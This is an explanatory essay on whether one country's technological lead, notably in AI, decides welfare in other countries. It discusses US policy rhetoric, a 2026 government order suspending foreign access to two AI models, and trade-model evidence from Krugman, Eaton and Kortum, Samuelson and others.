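# Whether one state's technological leadership determines welfare in other states

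## What does it mean to say that one country's technological lead decides how others live?

Technological leadership means being first or best in a technology. States have pursued it in textiles, steel, nuclear power and spaceflight, usually for income and military strength. Economists and scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much one country's position matters to people in other countries. A leader's inventions reach foreigners through trade and copying, but its power can also harm them. The question has returned with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because politicians, especially in the United States, now argue that the country that leads in AI will shape prosperity and security far beyond its borders.

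A much-quoted version of the argument comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials that delivered its final report to the US Congress in 2021. Its chair, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google), and vice chair, Robert Work (a former deputy secretary of defence), wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They argued that Americans needed to win for the sake of "our prosperity, security, and welfare". They also argued that the outcome mattered to people in other countries, because China already used AI for surveillance and repression at home and increasingly abroad, and democracies had to set the norms in what they described as a competition of values.

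The current US government states this more bluntly. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. The plan's introduction, as quoted by The Hill in July 2025, promised "military benefits" and compared the contest to the space race. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

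Taken literally, Trump's remark is about the winner. The winner could gain a great deal while a nurse in Ghana or a machinist in Poland lived much as they would have under any other winner. Yet people often defend the race on the ground that American dominance is essential for AI to go well for the world, as AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), a guest commentary, notes. The commentary adds that neither Washington nor Beijing has settled what winning is. Some strategists mean military supremacy, some mean dominating the market for AI, and some mean building a sphere of influence by trading access for allegiance. These goals would affect third countries very differently, because a state that wants market share has to sell to foreigners, while a state preparing for war has reason to keep its best systems from them.

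Critics of the race picture object that no country develops AI alone. Researchers publish much of their work, firms hire across borders, and suppliers in several countries contribute to the hardware. The commission accepted much of this. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same final report, describes a "complex web of supply chains, research partnerships, and business relationships" between the United States and China. It calls many of those relationships mutually beneficial and warns that cutting them could hurt Americans and have effects around the world. It recommends "targeted disentanglement" in sensitive sectors.

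Economic interdependence means that events in one economy change incomes, prices or production in another, so that both would lose something if the tie broke. Globalisation is the growth of such ties as goods, money, people and ideas cross borders more easily. Neither term implies that the parties depend on each other equally. The objection is right that no state owns AI from end to end, but a state's position can still matter, because some positions in the network are much harder to do without than others.

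### Four kinds of leadership

Much of the confusion comes from the word "leader", which covers at least four positions. In AI, different countries hold them.

A country can lead in invention by making a technology work first or by making the best version of it. American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese organisations 30, according to the United Nations University (UNU). But which country leads depends on the measure. China is ahead in the number of AI papers, citations and patent grants, and it had 41 of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

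Leading in production means making the physical goods that the technology needs. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, although its US expansion began operating in 2025. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but relies on Taiwan, an island of some 23 million people, for the chips inside them. Schmidt and Work warned in 2021 that 110 miles of water separated the plant that made most cutting-edge chips from China.

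A country can also lead in how widely its people use a technology. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the first quarter of 2026, the highest rate in the world. The United States ranked 21st with 31.3%, and the world figure was 17.8%. These figures are estimates. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that they start from anonymised records of activity on Microsoft products and adjust for device ownership and phone use. The resulting figure is the share of people who use AI at all, and it doesn't measure how much they benefit. Still, the gap of nearly 39 percentage points between the Emirates and the United States is hard to attribute to the adjustments, and it means that the main inventor of a technology need not be the country where the largest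 share of people use it.

Finally, a state can lead by controlling access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It is unsettled whether the government had the legal power to do this. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) cites a legal analysis pointing out that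 when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear what the export would be. Whether or not the order was legal, a single letter from a government department that had neither invented nor manufactured the technology stopped a service worldwide for 18 days.

These positions affect other people differently. An inventor adds to what anyone can eventually do, a producer affects price and supply, and a controller decides who gets the technology and when. Wide use, by contrast, benefits the users' own country first. The Emirates' high rate of use is good evidence that a country can adopt a technology widely without leading in inventing it, but part of that use depends on foreign suppliers, who could in principle withdraw.

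### Three comparisons

Anyone who says that leadership matters is comparing the world with an alternative, but participants in the debate often don't say which one. They may be comparing a world in which some country pushed the technology forward with one in which nobody did, or a world led by state A with one led by state B. Or they may hold the leader fixed and compare a large lead with a small one.

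A country can gain much more from a technology than it gains from having one state rather than another lead in it. Suppose average income in country C, which invents nothing, is 100 without a new technology, 130 if A leads in it and 127 if B does. With A in the lead, the technology is worth 30 to C, but only 3 of that depends on A leading rather than B, so 3 is the relevant number for deciding whether C should back A. Now suppose A is so far ahead that C has no other supplier, and A charges so much that C's income reaches only 115. C still gains from the technology, but it would gain more if the race were closer.

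Even the 30 may overstate the leader's contribution. If B would have invented the same thing four years after A, then A gave C four years of earlier use. Schmidt and Work also wrote that competition speeds up innovation. That is plausible, but the benefit comes from rivalry, so C would receive it whichever country came first.

Arguments about values belong to the comparison between A and B. If a Chinese lead would spread tools of repression and an American lead would not, the leader's identity matters even if incomes are the same in both cases. The case for preferring a particular state therefore needs separate evidence about how leaders behave. Arguments about dependence turn mostly on the width of the lead. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, if freely available models trail the best ones by a long way, countries without leading models of their own need the leader's permission to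 keep up, but if rivals quickly reproduce whatever the leader withholds, withholding achieves little. In July 2025 the commentary put the lag of the leading open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, at roughly half a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models closed "almost completely" in 2025, though the same chapter warns of growing doubts about the reliability of the benchmarks behind such comparisons. The claim that the race is neck and neck is in tension with the claim that its leader will dictate terms to the world. A narrow lead can still matter if a small head start turns into a large one, but that claim needs a separate argument.

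### Welfare, rank and Krugman's objection

Welfare here means how well people's lives go. The usual measures are real income per person, which is income adjusted for prices, and health and survival, such as life expectancy or the share of children who live to age five. These measures are incomplete because average income doesn't show how money is distributed within a country, and neither measure covers political freedom, a large part of the commission's concern.

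A country's share of world output is different from its residents' welfare, and confusing the two makes foreign success look like domestic loss. If a country's output grows from 25 units to 30 while world output grows from 100 to 150, its share falls from 25% to 20%. But if its population stays the same, output per person rises by a fifth and its residents are better off.

The best-known attack on this confusion is Paul Krugman's *Competitiveness* (1994), published in *Foreign Affairs* when American and European leaders feared that Japan was beating them in high technology. Krugman disputed President Clinton's description of each nation as "like a big corporation competing in the global marketplace". Countries do not go out of business, as a corporation does when it cannot pay its workers and suppliers. They also trade with each other far more than rival firms do. Hardly any of Coca-Cola's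 sales go to Pepsi's workers, so Pepsi's success tends to come at Coca-Cola's expense. The big industrial economies, however, are each other's main customers and suppliers, so if Europe does well, Americans get a larger market and better or cheaper imports.

Krugman allowed that this could fail. A country might grow more productive but have to sell its exports for less and less, which could leave its people poorer. Economists call this a worsening of the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. To see whether it had happened in the United States, Krugman compared two official statistics. Real gross national product (GNP) measures how much the country produces. "Command GNP" values exports by the imports they can buy, and so measures how much the country can purchase. If foreign competition were lowering living standards, command GNP should have grown noticeably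 more slowly than real GNP.

| Period | Real GNP per worker-hour, annual growth | Command GNP per worker-hour, annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–73 | 1.85% | 1.87% |
| 1973–90 | 0.73% | 0.65% |

In the later period, a gap of 0.08 percentage points a year opened, which adds up to just under 1.4% over 17 years. The slowdown in growth was far larger, and Krugman attributed 91% of it to slower productivity growth at home. He reported similar results for Japan and the European Community. One reason for the US result is that the country exported only about 10% of its output, so even a marked change in export prices could not change average income much.

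The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejected this argument. ITIF (2011) insisted that nations do compete, in innovation as well as in trade, and that the United States had come last of 40 countries and regions in improving its innovation competitiveness over a decade. But this ranking doesn't answer the argument, because it is a relative measure and a country can come last while its incomes rise. A milder academic reply, *The ‘dangerous obsession’ with cost competitiveness*, holds that policymakers never understood competitiveness quite as Krugman assumed, and that its link with protectionism was always weaker than he imagined. That may well be fair to the policymakers, but it doesn't challenge the arithmetic.

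The argument is limited by its figures, which come from large, rich economies that traded little relative to their size. A small country that exports half of what it makes could fare differently. More importantly, the test measures only the effect a foreign leader might have through prices. When an American factory became more productive by copying a Japanese method, the calculation counted the gain as domestic productivity growth. The figures are therefore good evidence against the view that a rival's success makes a large economy poorer through trade, but they are very little help in estimating how much of that economy's growth came from foreign ideas. Krugman also set aside rivalry for status and power, which he thought real but separate from the standard of living. They are less separate if a state can use its power to control what others may buy or do.

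### A strong claim and a weak one

The weak claim is that who leads in technology, and by how much, affects welfare in other countries. If either changed and everything else stayed the same, some people abroad would end up better or worse off. The strong claim is that the lead decides their welfare. Most of the difference between a good and a bad outcome in other countries would then depend on who leads and how far ahead they are, and those countries' own choices about schools, hospitals, power grids or law could do little to change the outcome.

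Almost nobody denies the weak claim, and one well-documented case is enough to establish it, such as an import that became cheaper because a foreign firm improved its methods. The shutdown of June 2026 comes close, since it shows that a government can interrupt a service for people everywhere. But only two models were unavailable, for 18 days, and people could still use others, so the shutdown barely tested whether such an interruption affects anyone's income or health.

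The strong claim needs much stronger evidence. When the lead passes from one state to another, or widens, living standards in third countries should change a lot, and by more than they do when those countries change their own policies. Countries that deal with the same leader on the same terms should also reach roughly similar living standards. If two of them have equal access to the same foreign technology and one grows rich while the other stays poor, something at home made the difference. The terms have to be the same because a leader may favour its allies, which could itself explain a gap between two followers.

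History provides a poor test of the claim that one country's technological lead decides how others live. Technological leadership has changed hands only a few times since the Industrial Revolution, generally alongside wars and new technologies that would have altered living standards anyway, so the effect of a change in leader is hard to isolate. The claim could also be false of every earlier technology and true of advanced AI, if an AI lead brought a degree of military or economic control that leads in steam or electricity never did. The question remains open for AI. AI Frontiers maintains that countries without frontier models, the most capable of their time, will have a great deal of influence over how AI affects people's lives, and also that the advanced economies among them control neither the computing power nor the models on which their plans depend. Both can be true as long as those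 who control the computing power and models are willing to sell access to them.

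## Does trade pass a leader's gains on to other countries?

People can benefit from a foreign technology without having it. When a factory abroad learns to build tractors in fewer hours, farmers elsewhere can buy cheaper tractors. Krugman's comparison of two American output statistics suggested that foreign progress had little effect on a large economy through prices. But it combined all foreign countries, so it couldn't show any one country's contribution. To isolate one country's effect, economists model who buys what from whom, change that country's productivity (its output per worker) in the model, and calculate how incomes elsewhere change.

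Most of this work uses gravity models, in which trade between two countries grows with the size of both economies and shrinks with the barriers between them. Those barriers include freight costs, tariffs, delays and the difficulty of making deals from far away.

### Three effects of a foreign improvement

*Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy* (Huang, Kleinman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a rise in foreign productivity affects income at home.

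When foreigners' incomes rise, they spend part of the extra money on the home country's products, and the added demand pushes up wages at home. This market-size effect is stronger for countries that earn more of their income in the foreign market.

The cross-substitution effect pushes down wages at home. Foreign goods have become cheaper relative to home goods, so buyers in every country switch to them. How much they switch depends on the trade elasticity, θ (theta). If θ is 4 and a country's goods become 1% more expensive relative to a rival's, spending on them falls by about 4% relative to spending on the rival's.

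Finally, consumers at home pay less for imports from the foreign country, so a given wage buys more. This cost-of-living effect is proportional to the share of their spending that goes to those imports.

The net effect on another country can be positive or negative. A country that buys a lot from the improving country usually gains. One that competes with it for customers and buys little from it can lose, because its wages fall and it gets few of the cheaper goods.

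A small example shows the sizes involved. Take two countries of equal size, Home and Foreign, which each spend 90% of their income on their own products, and let θ be 4. Foreign's productivity rises by 10%. The model's equations for small changes then give the following results, with Home's wage as the unit of account:

- Foreign's wage rises by about 8.8%, so the price of its goods falls by only about 1.2%.
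- Foreign's larger market adds about 0.9% to the demand for Home's work, and the switch to cheaper Foreign goods takes away the same amount.
- Home spends a tenth of its income on goods that are now 1.2% cheaper, so its real income rises by about 0.12%.

Foreign's real income rises by about 9.9%. Nearly all of the gain stays in Foreign because the extra demand for its goods raises the wages of the people who make them. Home receives only the part that remains as a lower price. That part would be larger if Foreign's products were harder to replace. With a θ of 1, Foreign would have to cut its price by about 3.6% to sell its extra output, and Home would gain 0.36%.

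### The income formula

In this family of models, one equation gives a country's real income. Home's goods cost its wage divided by its productivity, w/z. Call the average price of everything that people at home buy P. The share of their spending that goes to home goods, the domestic trade share s, depends on how those two prices compare: s = ((w/z)/P)^(−θ). Solving for the real wage, w/P, gives real income U:

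U = z × (1/s)^(1/θ)

A country that doesn't trade spends all its money at home, so s is 1 and its income is z. Any income above z is the gain from trade. With θ at 4, a country is about 2.7% richer than it would be without trade if it spends 90% of its money at home, and about 13.6% richer if it spends 60%. These results depend heavily on θ. Huang and colleagues use 4 as their central value and consider anything from 2 to 12 plausible.

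| Domestic trade share | Gain if θ = 2 | Gain if θ = 4 | Gain if θ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 29.1% | 13.6% | 4.3% |

The gain shrinks as θ rises because buyers who switch easily between countries' products lose little by going without foreign ones.

Foreign technology enters the formula only through s, which limits how much a foreign leader can contribute through trade. If a country's income is 102.7 with trade and 100 without it, losing every foreign supplier at once would lower its income by 2.7. As long as the country's own productivity stays the same, its income can't fall by more than that if it loses its most advanced foreign supplier or if the lead passes from one supplier to another.

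A country's income rises in proportion to its own productivity. If productivity z rises by 10% and the domestic share s doesn't change, income also rises by 10%. For trade to raise income by the same 10% in a country that starts with a domestic share of 90%, the share would have to fall to about 61%.

The formula also explains why large countries gain least. An American firm can find most of what it needs from other American firms, so the United States has a high s, and even a big improvement abroad affects only a small part of its spending. A small country makes a narrower range of things and has to buy the rest from foreigners. In *Trade Theory with Numbers*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013) apply a version of the formula, with a trade elasticity of 5, to 2008 data for 27 European Union members and 13 other major countries. They express the gain as the share of current income a country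 would lose if trade stopped. Brazil would lose 1.5%, Japan 1.7% and the United States 1.8%, compared with 7.6% for Slovakia, 8.0% for Ireland and 8.1% for Hungary.

### Better technology in the United States or Germany

Those figures measure the value of all trade with all countries. To estimate how much one country's technological progress benefits others, Eaton and Kortum (2002), in *Technology, Geography, and Trade*, simulated an improvement in a single country's technology, using 1990 data on manufacturing trade among 19 rich countries. In their model, every country can make every good, but its efficiency varies from good to good. Buyers get each good from the country that can deliver it at the lowest cost, including the costs of distance and borders.

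Eaton and Kortum use a number they call the state of technology to represent how efficient a country tends to be across all goods. They raised it by 20%, first for the United States and then for Germany. At their central value for θ, 8.28, this raises average efficiency in manufacturing by only about 2.2%. They then expressed each country's percentage gain in real income as a share of the innovating country's percentage gain.

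The simulation has two versions. In one, workers can leave manufacturing for other jobs at the same wage, so foreign progress affects them only through lower prices. In the other, they have to stay, and factory wages fall when foreign competitors improve. The table gives the results for eight of the countries.

| Country | US improves, workers can move | US improves, workers cannot move | Germany improves, workers can move | Germany improves, workers cannot move |
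|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 87.4 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Australia | 27.1 | 14.9 | 12.3 | 4.4 |
| United Kingdom | 14.6 | 0.5 | 38.3 | 1.6 |
| Netherlands | 12.8 | 6.8 | 63.5 | 8.3 |
| Austria | 9.3 | 2.9 | 61.8 | 5.4 |
| Germany | 9.7 | −11.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Japan | 6.6 | −0.8 | 5.9 | −0.2 |
| United States | 100 | 100 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

When workers can move, every country gains, but very unevenly. Canada, which borders the United States and is much smaller, receives almost as large a percentage gain as the innovator. Japan, which is large and far away, gets little from either country. When workers can't move, most of the gains shrink, and Germany loses from American progress. An unusually large share of German income came from manufacturing, so the fall in factory wages outweighed the benefit of cheaper goods.

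Eaton and Kortum conclude that a country benefits greatly from foreign technology through trade only if it is near the source and can shift workers out of manufacturing.

The results show that the leader's identity can matter even when all potential leaders behave alike. An improvement that raises German incomes by 1% raises Austrian incomes by about 0.6% if workers can move, while an improvement that raises American incomes by 1% raises Austrian incomes by only about 0.09%. Austria therefore has a good reason, unrelated to German values or policy, to prefer that progress happen in Germany, while Canada would prefer that it happen in the United States.

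But conditions at home matter just as much. If Austria's factory workers cannot change jobs, its share of the German gain drops from 61.8% to 5.4%, slightly less than it would get if the improvement happened in the United States. Real labour markets lie between full mobility and complete immobility. Still, a government that helps people change jobs can affect how much its country gains from foreign progress, which counts against the strong claim that the lead decides welfare and domestic choices do little.

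The figure for Canada is probably too high. Eaton and Kortum note that their model predicts much more trade between Canada and the United States than actually took place, and this extra trade presumably passes on too much of the American gain. They also warn that the simulations "should not be seen as definitive policy analysis", because the model is so simple. The ranking of the countries is more credible than the exact percentages, since it follows from size and distance, which refining the model would not change.

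The gains from trade in manufactures were also modest in absolute terms. In the version of the model where workers can move, ending all such trade would have cost Japan 0.2% of its income, the United States 0.8%, Canada 6.5% and Belgium 10.3%. These losses would more than double with θ at 3.60, the lowest of the three values that Eaton and Kortum consider.

### The rise of Japan and China

Eaton and Kortum studied a hypothetical improvement, whereas Huang and colleagues estimated how two real cases of rapid catch-up, Japan's and China's, affected other countries. They collected trade, output and population figures for 75 countries from 1960 to 2020. For each year, they calculated the productivity levels and trade barriers that would make the model reproduce the figures exactly. Then they held everything at its 2020 value except China's productivity, which they set to its level in each earlier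 year. They estimated the effect of China's growth by comparing the simulated world with China's 1960 productivity to the one with its 2020 productivity.

China's growth lowered the American share of world output by more percentage points than any other country's. This was mostly because China's own output made the world total larger, and partly because buyers switched from American to Chinese goods. China's growth still raised American welfare, by less than 0.2%, because it made consumer goods cheaper. All the other countries in the sample gained as well, by roughly 0.1% to 1.1%. The American gain was among the smaller ones because the United States buys so much from its own producers.

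Japan's case is more relevant to leadership because, on this measure, Japan briefly took the lead. Its productivity caught up with the American level over three decades, passed it in the early 1990s and then fell behind again. The study converts output at market exchange rates, so the strong yen of those years may have made Japan's productivity look higher than it was. While Japan was catching up, the American share of world output fell and American welfare, counting only effects through trade, rose. Both changes reversed when Japan slipped back, but the whole movement in welfare was less than 0.1%.

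Falling trade barriers had a similar effect. Between 1960 and 2020, other countries' barriers to world markets fell further than those of the United States. This reduced the American share of output but raised American welfare, by less than 1%.

A country's own productivity mattered far more than productivity growth abroad. When Huang and colleagues let only American productivity change, their model came close to the actual American share of world output as far back as the late 1980s. Matching earlier years also required including the recovery of Western Europe and Japan. In the formula for living standards, a country's own productivity raises its income roughly one for one, whereas six decades of Chinese growth raised living standards in any other country by at most about 1%.

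Huang and colleagues measure each country's productivity relative to the average of all 75 countries in the same year, so the China figure excludes progress that all countries share. When they simulate China with its 1960 productivity, they keep it at its 1960 position relative to the average, which means its productivity still grows as fast as the average. If China's productivity had not grown at all for 60 years, that would have hurt its trading partners more.

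Other studies with more detailed models agree about the size of the effect but disagree about its direction. Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, estimated productivity growth in each Chinese industry between 1995 and 2007. They found that it had changed real incomes in the world's largest economies by between −0.2% and +0.2%, with an average of zero. One reason the effects were so small is that imports from China made up only 1.3% of these countries' spending on average, even in 2007. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014), in *The Global Welfare Impact of China*, compared the actual world with one in which China didn't trade. They found that China's trade raised welfare by 0.13% on average across their sample. Malaysia gained the most among China's partners, at 0.80%, while nine countries lost, with Honduras losing the most, at 0.27%.

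The finding that every country gained is less secure than the finding that the effects were small. Hsieh and Ossa point out that in Eaton and Kortum's model, a country improves in all industries at once, so its progress always favours its exports and makes them cheaper for other countries. Huang and colleagues' model has only one industry and is similarly biased toward gains for other countries. If a country can improve in some industries but not others, its trading partners can lose.

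### What the small numbers leave out

Huang and colleagues list most of the omissions themselves. Some would make the effect of foreign technology look larger and some smaller.

Models with a single industry lump the products that are hardest to replace together with everything else. For example, a country might spend 5% of its income on advanced machinery, make only 2% of that machinery itself and produce everything else at home. About 95% of its spending would then be on domestic goods, and a one-industry model with an elasticity of 4 would put its gains from trade at about 1.2% of income. Treating machinery as a separate industry with the same elasticity raises the gains to 4.8%. If foreign machines are very hard to replace, so that the elasticity for machinery is 1, the gains reach about 18%.

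Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare use real data to show how much this matters. They first divided each economy into several industries, then added intermediate goods, which firms buy to make other goods. A cheaper imported part lowers the price of domestic products, and other domestic firms use some of those products as inputs, so the saving multiplies. The table gives the income each country would lose if all trade stopped, for the versions of the model in which firms have no power to set prices.

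| Country | One industry | Several industries | Several industries and intermediate goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| Japan | 1.7% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Canada | 3.8% | 17.4% | 30.2% |
| Belgium | 7.5% | 32.7% | 54.6% |
| Average of all countries | 4.4% | 15.3% | 26.9% |

In the most detailed version of the model, a small country like Belgium owes more than half its income to trade, and the most that foreign technology could contribute is much higher than the simple one-industry formula suggests. Part of the difference comes from assuming that people spend a fixed share of their income on each kind of good, however expensive it becomes. In reality, they would buy less of some goods and find alternatives. The larger figures may therefore overstate the loss from ending trade, while the one-industry figures probably understate it.

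The estimates for China can't be scaled up in the same proportion, though, because Hsieh and Ossa's model, like di Giovanni and colleagues', already includes several industries and intermediate goods, and both studies still found effects well below 1%. Including this detail greatly raises the estimated value of having foreign suppliers at all, but it has much less effect on the estimated value of one supplier becoming more productive, as long as buyers can also turn to others. A technological leader that is the only source of something essential would be a different case, and trade with China as a whole provides little evidence about it.

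The gains to other countries also depend on which industries improve. Di Giovanni and colleagues simulated two patterns of Chinese productivity growth, each raising productivity by 14% on average. Other countries gained an average of 0.01% when every Chinese industry improved equally, and 0.42% when the weakest industries improved fastest. The economist Paul Samuelson had described a case in which this second pattern harms the trading partner, but the simulation, which included many countries, mostly gave the opposite result. An additional good supplier was worth more to buyers in China's weak industries, such as computing machinery, because fewer countries were productive in them than in its strong industries, such as clothing.

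All these figures are national averages, so if a town's main factory closes because of foreign competition and everyone in the country pays slightly less for furniture, the result can count as a gain. Hsieh and Ossa cite work by David Autor and colleagues, who found that American areas more exposed to Chinese imports had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour market. Eaton and Kortum's version with immobile workers accounts for some of this, but the result is still one number for each country. These models also measure welfare only by what people can buy, so an imported medicine counts according to what people spend on it, which may be very little compared with its effect on their survival.

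The models' assumption about pricing is another weak point when applied to a technological leader. Eaton and Kortum, like Huang and colleagues, assume that many firms compete and sell at cost, so buyers get any saving that higher wages don't absorb. A company with a technology nobody else has can keep its price up and take the saving as profit. Foreigners would then gain less from the leader's progress than the models predict until a competitor caught up. A leader's government could also use foreign buyers' dependence to extract political concessions. Huang and colleagues mention the growing research on such pressure but leave it out of their estimates.

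The largest omission is that the models, like Krugman's calculation, count improvements a country owes to foreigners as domestic productivity growth. Trade can itself cause such improvements. According to Hsieh and Ossa, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that competition from China led European firms to upgrade their technology. The small estimates therefore measure only the effect of foreign technology through traded goods, which is one of several ways it can affect a country. The finding that domestic productivity matters far more than trade is solid, but it doesn't show that domestic invention matters far more too, since much of a country's productivity may rest on ideas from abroad.

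## When can technical progress abroad make people poorer?

In some trade models, every country gains from technical progress abroad, while in others a few countries lose. The result depends largely on which goods the foreign country learns to make better. The British economist John Hicks explained why in a lecture at Oxford in 1953, when European countries were struggling to earn enough dollars to pay for American goods. Harry Johnson summarised the argument soon afterwards, writing that technical progress in the United States strongly favoured goods that replaced imports, and so imposed "a real loss on the outside world".

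Hicks's reasoning implies that a country tends to help its trading partners when it gets better at making the goods it exports, because it sells more of them at a lower price. When it gets better at making the goods it imports, it needs less from abroad, so its suppliers have to cut their prices and their exports pay for fewer imports. Johnson (1959), in *Economic Development and International Trade*, later analysed how different kinds of growth change a country's demand for imports.

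Hsieh and Ossa illustrate the rule with a hypothetical world in which China and the United States are the same size and have two industries each. Productivity in one Chinese industry rises by 10%. American real income rises by 0.8% if China is a net exporter of that industry's goods and by 0.4% if its trade in them is balanced, but falls by 0.2% if China is a net importer. The loss is smaller than the gain because firms in the same industry make different versions of a product, so China exports some goods even in an industry where it mostly imports, and those exports become cheaper.

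### Samuelson's example

The rule became publicly controversial in 2004, when the Nobel laureate Paul Samuelson applied it to the rise of China and India. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, Samuelson (2004) objected to fellow economists' assurances to the public that a country's winners from trade must gain more than its losers lose.

Samuelson's main example has two countries and two goods. The United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2, while a Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. People in both countries spend half their income on each good, so Samuelson can measure a country's real income as the square root of the product of the amounts it consumes of the two goods.

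Without trade, each country divides its workers equally between the two goods. The United States makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, so its real income is √(100 × 25) = 50, or 0.5 per head. China makes 25 and 100, so its real income is also 50, but only 0.05 per head.

With free trade, Americans make only good 1 and the Chinese make only good 2. Each country produces 200 units and exchanges half of them, so both consume 100 units of each good. American income per head doubles to 1.0.

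Suppose China becomes four times as productive in good 2, its export. It makes 800 units, and the price of good 2 falls to a quarter of the price of good 1. Americans still make 200 units of good 1, but they can now consume 100 of them and trade the other 100 for 400 units of good 2. Their income doubles again, to 2.0 per head.

Suppose instead that China improves in good 1, the American export. The amount a Chinese worker can make rises from 0.05 to 0.8 units, still less than half the American level. In both countries, making one more unit of good 2 now means giving up four units of good 1. Neither country can get a better deal from the other than it gets at home, so trade stops and American income falls back to 0.5 per head.

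| Situation | US income per head | China's income per head | Total world income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.10 | 200 |
| Free trade, China improves fourfold in good 2 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 400 |
| Free trade, China improves sixteenfold in good 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 250 |

When China catches up in good 1, its total income doubles from 100 to 200 and America's halves from 100 to 50, so world income still rises from 200 to 250. China could in principle compensate America for its whole loss and still be better off, but the market does not require it to. China's income per head is 0.20 whichever good it improves in, so it has no reason to prefer the improvement that helps Americans. A leader and a follower can therefore have opposed interests even if neither wants to harm the other.

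Samuelson acknowledged that this example is unrealistic because trade disappears. An appendix adds a third good, and each country initially makes half the world's supply of it. China then doubles its productivity in the third good and becomes the only producer. Trade increases and world income rises by 19%, but American income falls by 20.6%. Americans lose because China has moved workers from good 2 to the third good, and good 2 now costs twice as much relative to American exports. They can still buy the third good on the same terms as before.

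Foreign progress that affects a country only through prices can at most take away its gains from trade. In Samuelson's two-good example, American income can't fall below 0.5, because Americans can always make both goods themselves. Trade accounts for half of American income in that example, but Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's estimates for the real United States range from 1.8% to 8.3%. Their estimates for Belgium go as high as 54.6%. A small country that trades heavily could therefore lose a much larger share of its income to this kind of foreign progress than the United States could.

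The loss can also shrink if the follower keeps improving. If China went on to match American productivity in good 1, Americans would still be two and a half times as productive in good 2, so they would switch to making good 2 and sell some to China. Under the same assumptions, their income would recover to about 0.79 per head. Two countries gain least from trade when their relative strengths are the same, and they gain more again once those strengths diverge.

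Ruffin and Jones, in *International Technology Transfer*, give an example in which the leader gains when another country acquires some of its technology. Their home country has 100 workers and needs one worker to make a unit of either good. The foreign country has 480 workers and needs six to make a unit of good 1 and four to make a unit of good 2. Home exports good 1, and trade raises its income by 9.5% compared with no trade. The foreign country then acquires Home's method for making good 1, free of charge. Home's entire export industry disappears, but its workers move to good 2, and imports of good 1 become so cheap that Home's gain from trade rises to 100%. Home benefits only because it keeps a large lead in good 2. If the foreign country acquired both methods, trade would stop and Home would lose all its gains from trade.

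A country's own progress can make it poorer. In another variation on Samuelson's example, buyers want little more of good 2 however cheap it gets. When China quadruples its output, the price falls sharply and China's share of world income drops from a half to a fifth. China's total income falls from 100 to 64, while American income rises from 100 to 256. This is an extreme case of the worsening terms of trade that Krugman allowed for.

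Samuelson did not conclude that governments should block imports, and warned that a democracy that did so to defend itself may be "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". He thought that catch-up abroad had arguably slowed American growth since 1945 without making Americans poorer in absolute terms, but he didn't estimate how much it had slowed. Three trade economists, Jagdish Bhagwati, Arvind Panagariya and T.N. Srinivasan, replied that the example wasn't really about outsourcing, which had made the article newsworthy. According to Econlib's *Outsourcing Mud* (2004), they read it as a case in which foreigners learn to do everything Americans can do and stop exporting cheap goods to them. That reading seems right, and it makes the example more relevant to technological leadership, because the loss comes from the spread of know-how.

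### Gomory and Baumol's turning point

In Samuelson's example, technology determines which country makes what. Ralph Gomory, a former research director at IBM, and the economist William Baumol argued in *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000) that history and policy also affect this. The book's first chapter appears in the Wilson Center's *New Thinking in International Trade*.

Gomory and Baumol point out that in industries such as cars and aircraft, a newcomer has to start on a very large scale against established firms, so a country can keep an industry for decades because a war or a single entrepreneur happened to start it there. In industries that need less scale, such as shoemaking, a multinational company can teach its methods to workers almost anywhere. Industries can therefore be divided between countries in many ways, unlike in the textbook example, where climate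 and established skills leave only one sensible arrangement, with Portugal making wine and England making cloth. Market forces tend to preserve whichever division exists, and the divisions that are best for one country tend to be poor ones for its trading partner.

A rich country benefits when a very poor partner acquires industries and becomes more productive, but only until the partner reaches a certain level of development, usually still far below the rich country's own. After that, each additional industry the partner gains makes the rich country poorer. Gomory and Baumol concluded that the United States benefited from progress in India or Indonesia but should stay as far ahead as possible of France, Germany and Japan.

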